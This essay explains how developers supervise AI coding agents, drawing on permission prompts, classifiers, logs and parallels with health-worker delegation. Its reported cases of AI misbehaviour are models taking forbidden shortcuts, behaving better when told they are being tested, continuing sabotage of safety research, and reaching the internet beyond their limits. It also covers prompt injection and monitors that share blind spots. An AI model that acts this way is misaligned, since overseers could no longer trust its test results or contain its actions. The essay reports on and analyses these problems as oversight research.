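Utah's physicians review one kind of decision, whether to renew a prescription. A developer who supervises a coding agent must judge many kinds, because the agent searches a company's code, edits files, runs commands and tests its own work. Coding is also the most common use of agents. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and a coding agent called Claude Code, sampled almost a million actions by its customers' agents and found that software engineering accounted for nearly half (*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, 2026).

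### From request to merged change

Suppose a developer asks an agent to find out why invoices for Australian customers show the wrong date. The work might go like this:

1. The agent searches the code and reads files. Reading changes nothing, so the developer has put it on a list of actions that need no approval.
2. The agent wants to install a software package. The developer sees a permission prompt, which shows the command and asks whether to allow it.
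3. The agent tries to open the live customer database. The company's settings block this, whatever the developer would have clicked.
4. The developer notices that the agent is rewriting the whole calendar, interrupts it, and explains that only the invoice page is wrong.
5. The agent runs the tests and submits a pull request, a proposed set of changes that other people can examine.
6. The tests run again automatically, and a second agent looks for faults.
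7. A colleague reads the changes and merges them into the main code. If the dates are still wrong after release, the company can restore the old version.

The permission prompt is prospective review of one action. The colleague's review of the pull request is also prospective for customers, because it happens before the change reaches them, but it comes after everything the agent did on the developer's computer. If the agent deleted the only copy of a file there, rejecting the pull request would not restore it.

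Companies involve people at different points. According to InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026), an OpenAI team built ChatGPT's advertising product without any human-written code. The team relied on several layers of tests, sandboxes (isolated environments that limit what an agent can reach), and reviews of pull requests in batches. OpenAI has also automated much of the work of fixing slowdowns in ChatGPT. After an alert, an agent looks for the cause, and its diagnosis goes through an adversarial review before anyone relies on it. Anthropic's engineers sometimes make only the final decision. In an example from The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), Claude worked out why a pipeline had failed, fixed it and tested the result, but left an engineer to decide whether the fix should go live.

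Software can also answer the permission prompts. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, lets many commands through because they are on an approved list or run in a sandbox. A classifier, a separate AI model, reviews actions that need more thought and blocks about 4% of them. When an action is blocked, the agent gets an explanation and can try something narrower or safer. In this mode, the agent interrupts the user in only about 7% of chats.

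### What experienced users do

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with automatic approval of every action in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is the period from when the agent starts working to when it stops, typically 45 seconds.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

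That is plausible, but the figures are also compatible with less careful supervision. The users had all signed up within the previous five months, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who distrusted the agent had probably stopped using it long before reaching that number. Across all users, only 32% of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or correct something, while 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. If experienced users had the same mix, they supplied context or corrected the agent in about three turns out of 100. Anthropic did not measure whether they stepped in before any damage was done.

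The agent can also stop on its own. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks, and more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Only 11% of its stops were requests for approval before acting.

Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that Claude may not stop at the right moments. The warning deserves more weight, because the study counted only the questions Claude asked and so did not measure how often it failed to escalate when it should have. The pneumonia trials had the same gap when supervisors re-examined only the children whom workers had already classed as severe.

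People were involved in 87% of coding agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex, and Anthropic considers both figures upper bounds. In the South African HIV clinics, doctors kept the complicated patients and nurses took the routine ones. With coding agents this pattern is partly reversed, because a complex task has too many steps for anyone to approve one by one.

Less supervision has not obviously made the results worse. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But the models and the product improved over the same months, and code is easy to test. Anthropic cautions that the shift away from approval may be slower in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it, and medicine is often such a field.

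### Why approving nearly everything protects little

A permission prompt protects users only if they would refuse a harmful action. The programmer Simon Willison argues that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not make them safe, because they tire of it.

A rough calculation shows why. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. If a prompt appeared every two minutes and one action in 1,000 were harmful (both invented figures), a user would see 600 prompts a week and a harmful one about every 12 days. Clicking "allow" without reading would be correct 999 times out of 1,000, while reading each prompt for ten seconds would take 100 minutes a week, nearly all of it spent on harmless actions.

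Users who approve almost every prompt may still be paying attention. In this example, a careful user who refused every harmful action would approve 99.9% of prompts, and a careless one would approve 100%. A company could not use its approval figures to tell these users apart, so a person's approval is weak evidence that an action was safe. Like a clinic testing its reviewers, the company would have to plant some actions that a careful user should refuse.

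The approval prompt also shows the action the agent proposes but not everything the agent has read, so the user approving it can be in the position of the consultant who heard only the physician associate's account. Willison worries most about prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material the agent reads. The resulting action may look like ordinary work.

Asking for approval less often may help. Anthropic classified only 0.8% of the actions it sampled as irreversible, such as emailing a customer. If the tool asked only about irreversible actions, a user whose agent took 600 actions a week would see about five prompts at that rate, and could spend several minutes on each. However, a reversible action can still do harm before anyone reverses it. The tool would also need a fixed list of irreversible commands, because an agent that mistook an irreversible action for a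 reversible one would not ask about it.

Another remedy is auto mode, in which a model approves actions on the user's behalf. Willison thinks it is better than constant prompts, but notes that it would have failed to prevent the action in 11% of cases. Whether that is too many depends on how many harmful actions the user would have missed. Auto mode is much better than a tired user who overlooks half of them, but a rested user who sees five prompts a week might do better than auto mode.

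Anthropic opposes rules that would make people approve every action, arguing that this adds friction without necessarily adding safety. It sells the agent, so it has an interest in fewer prompts, but the argument is convincing for routine, reversible steps. It is weaker for the few actions that nobody can undo, where a second look may be imperfect but adds little friction.

### Setting scope task by task

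Coding agents are much better at some tasks than others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed the company's researchers' tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that, from August to mid-October, the estimated rate was 79% for monitoring training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users. An overall success rate would be a poor guide to either task.

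These figures support setting scope task by task. To decide which tasks to include, a delegator needs to know both the success rate and how many failures someone will catch. The first row of the table follows from OpenAI's estimates, and the second is invented.

| | Monitoring training runs | Writing serving code |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per 100 tasks | 21 | 75 |
| Share of failures that checks catch | 50% | 90% |
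| Failures nobody catches, per 100 tasks | 10.5 | 7.5 |

Faulty code often fails a test, but when an agent overlooks a problem in a training run, a reviewer may see no sign of the mistake unless someone else was also watching the run. The agent could therefore cause more unnoticed failures when monitoring runs than when writing code, even though it is better at monitoring.

Checking also takes time. If a person needs four hours for a task and 24 minutes to check the agent's attempt, delegating it at a 25% success rate takes 0.4 + 0.75 × 4 = 3.4 hours of human time on average, assuming the person redoes every failure from scratch. At 79%, the average is about 1.2 hours. But if checking takes two hours, delegation at 25% takes five hours, one more than doing the work by hand. In general, delegation saves time when the success rate is higher than the checking time divided by the time the task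 takes a person.

The estimates share a weakness with the surgical studies. OpenAI's researchers chose which tasks to delegate, and doctors in those studies seem to have taken the harder cases. The agents' success rate on tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and their rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they assigned, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from better agents. Either way, a list of permitted tasks drawn up in March would have been out of date by October.

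It is also unclear at first what type of task some requests involve, just as emergency departments receive patients who have not been diagnosed. Fixing a problem reported as "the app is slow" might take one changed line or a new database, and a scope defined task by task gives little protection until someone has worked out which.

Published schemes for autonomy differ in what they classify. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define five levels by the user's role, from operator to observer. Like Das and Grant's test for health workers, their scheme depends on what the person does, not on what the worker can do. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) rate an agent separately on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Anthropic cites both papers. Google DeepMind's delegation paper, by Tomašev and colleagues, bases the strictness of control on the action, with tighter control over irreversible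 actions.

Levels based on the user's role are useful to someone deciding how much staff time an agent will need. But a single level describes the invoice task poorly, because the developer was close to an observer while the agent read files and close to an operator after interrupting it. Google DeepMind's approach handles this better, and it fits OpenAI's uneven results, since one agent can have wide freedom on one task and very little on the next. Separating autonomy from efficacy also helps, because a company can give an agent full autonomy over work it usually gets wrong.

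### Errors that every copy shares

So far, supervising a coding agent looks much like supervising a health worker. One difference is that a thousand copies of a model, unlike a thousand nurses, are in many respects one worker.

Suppose one nurse in 100 does not know that two drugs are dangerous together. About 1% of the patients who take both drugs will then be at risk. If a single model does the nurses' work instead, and there is a 1% chance that it has the same gap, there is a 99% chance that the gap puts no patients at risk and a 1% chance that it puts all of them at risk. The expected harm is the same, but the worst case is 100 times larger.

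Shared errors also weaken a second check. Suppose an agent gets a share *e* of its cases wrong, and a reviewer is bound to miss a share *s* of those errors because it has the same blind spots. If the reviewer also misses a share *m* of the remaining errors, the error rate after review is

*e* × (*s* + (1 − *s*) × *m*)

With *e* and *m* both at 10%, a reviewer with no shared blind spots reduces the error rate to 1%. If half of the agent's errors fall in shared blind spots, the rate falls only to 5.5%, and if all of them do, it stays at 10%. This matters because companies commonly use one AI agent to monitor another, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a British government research body.

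A model from another company might share fewer blind spots, but the evidence for that is thin. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 justified its actions with faulty reasoning. When researchers at UK AISI recreated the situation, the same reasoning recurred often, and they found similar results in other companies' models. We can't infer the value of *s* for ordinary coding mistakes from this one unusual scenario.

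Errors can also spread when agents build on each other's work. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI withdrew three mathematical manuscripts in October 2026, a day after releasing its results, because a sign error undermined one argument and the work that depended on it.

Health workers share errors too, because they learn from the same teachers and guidelines. In one of the caesarean studies, for example, nearly all the operations used the kind of cut that reopens more often. The difference between health workers and coding agents is therefore one of degree. A shared error is also easier to catch because it repeats, and reviewers are more likely to notice 50 identical mistakes than 50 unrelated ones.

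### Updates that void the record

A clinic that has watched a nurse for a year has good reason to expect similar work next month, but an AI agent's past work may not predict its behavior after a model update, because the new version may behave differently in ways nobody intended.

An informal experiment by a LessWrong contributor, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gives an idea of how different two versions of a model can be. On a task with a tempting but forbidden shortcut, Claude Fable 5.1 took the shortcut in 57% of runs and Fable 5.2 in 34%. A company that relied on the old version's figure would have overestimated the new version's rate, which is safer than underestimating it.

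An update can improve one behavior and worsen another. UK AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 refused to help with safety research substantially less often than earlier models, and that neither spontaneously tried to sabotage it. But Mythos Preview continued sabotage already under way at roughly twice the rate of the older Opus 4.6. A company that tested only for refusals would have missed this and considered the new model an improvement.

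A clinic also loses a track record when an experienced nurse leaves, but it usually replaces one person at a time, and the remaining staff can watch the newcomer. A model update replaces the whole workforce at once. For staged autonomy, the safest assumption is that each new version has no track record beyond what rerunning the old tests can show.

### Speed, and having no licence to lose

Agents can also produce work faster than anyone can read it. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's researchers each ran an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays of agent work per day, and that more than two thirds of them had daily peaks of at least four agents at once. A researcher would have about ten and a half minutes to review each hour of that work if they reviewed for eight hours a day, and about 80 seconds if they reviewed for one.

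Runtime is a crude measure, since an agent may spend much of it waiting for a program to finish. It still suggests that a supervisor's span of control should not be set by the number of agents. A psychiatrist in Lagos was responsible for about 177 trained workers, but each worker could see only a limited number of patients a day, while a single agent can produce more work than its supervisor can read.

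The delegator partly controls this speed. Most software changes, unlike a sick child, can wait for the supervisor to catch up, so a company can limit how many changes its agents submit each day, though it then loses some of the benefit of delegation. OpenAI's researchers already complain of "AI slop", and a longer queue of poor changes may tempt reviewers to read less carefully.

Software has no professional licence to lose, but the grandmothers who counselled patients in Harare and the villagers who gave out malaria suppositories had none either. Many delegated workers have done well without a licence, so the lack of one seems less important than it first appears. None of the trials measured how much the fear of losing a licence improves care.

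A licence does provide someone to hold responsible. When AI agents act outside the limits people set for them, as they sometimes have, the company behind them has to answer for it. EconoTimes reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over such incidents and is asking a court to require safeguards. A lawsuit can change how a company tests and restricts its agents, but it takes much longer than taking one worker off a rota.

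### Behaviour under test

People tend to work more carefully when a supervisor is in the room. AI models may do the same when they see signs of a test, and recent models are more likely to suspect one. In tests by UK AISI, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as intended) in 96% of cases.

A model that suspects it is being tested may not behave differently. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes awareness from "evaluation invariance", which means behaving the same way whether or not the model believes it is in a test. Anthropic examined its models' internal activity for a link between suspicion and behaviour. In 43% of its audit transcripts, signs that Mythos 5.2 was treating the situation as a test seemed connected to a concrete choice, up from 36%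 for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction.

peralice's experiment measured the change directly, for a different model and a single task. A line at the start of the instructions told the model that it was in a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 then took the forbidden shortcut in 7% of runs instead of 34%. For Fable 5.1 the same line made almost no difference, with 53% instead of 57%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, so the size of the effect may not hold elsewhere.

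Even a smaller effect would weaken the case for trusting an agent after a period of close review. Suppose an agent made serious errors five times as often in ordinary use as in cases it classified as tests. If it classified all of Utah's first 250 cases as tests, finding no serious errors in them would be compatible with an error rate of about 6% afterwards, not 1.2%. The trials of health workers also had closer supervision than ordinary programmes, but nobody found that a single sentence changed a nurse's error rate fivefold.

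One response to test awareness is to make tests more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) simulated a coding assistant inside an AI laboratory, and models from 2025 were close to chance at telling the test transcripts from real use. The later results for Mythos 5.2 suggest that this may not last. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divides oversight into audits before deployment, monitoring during use and investigation after incidents. Test awareness is mainly a problem for audits. Reviewers who pick real cases at random after the agent has finished do not have to disguise anything, because the agent could not have known which cases they would pick.

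That protection is also incomplete. UK AISI found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether someone is monitoring them, so an agent might behave well wherever it expects any review. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

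### Where software is easier to supervise

Some differences favour the AI agent. The most useful is that a coding agent's log can include every file the agent read and every command it ran. A health worker's register shows only what the worker wrote down, and investigators in Tanzania could not explain some maternal deaths because the records were too poor.

Complete logs let a company that discovers a problem search for other cases of it. After four incidents in which Claude models reached the open internet during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic scanned its transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. At one minute per transcript, the review would have taken a person about 77 working years. Claude found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

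Those four incidents also served as a weak test of the search, because a search that misses almost half of all such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time or more. The reviewer was also Claude, which may share blind spots with the models whose transcripts it read. Logs are also a less reliable record of why an agent did something than of what it did. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that invalid justifications in a model's reasoning could make monitoring harder, and UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new and poorly understood.

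Software tests can also be repeated. An agent can face the same case 100 times with no memory of the earlier attempts, whereas a nurse can see a patient for the first time only once. Cursor ran cases repeatedly to find those where its classifier's result kept changing, then adjusted the classifier until it was more consistent. The UK researchers could recreate the Mythos 5 incident and vary the details, which a coroner investigating a death cannot do.

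Their results also show why quizzing an agent on its rules is not enough. Mythos 5 often took an action in the simulation even when it said, if asked directly, that the action would harm real people. Health workers can also know a rule and break it, but an agent's behaviour is easy to test directly.

Finally, a software company can change an agent's instructions for every user in an afternoon. By contrast, the WHO took 13 years after the Haripur results to suggest that community workers treat chest indrawing at home, and each country then had to retrain its workers. A bad change to an agent spreads as fast as a good one, so it makes sense to give a new version to a few users first and compare their results with everyone else's. Health systems can test a new rule this way too, as the Free State did with 16 of its 31 clinics, but that trial took years.
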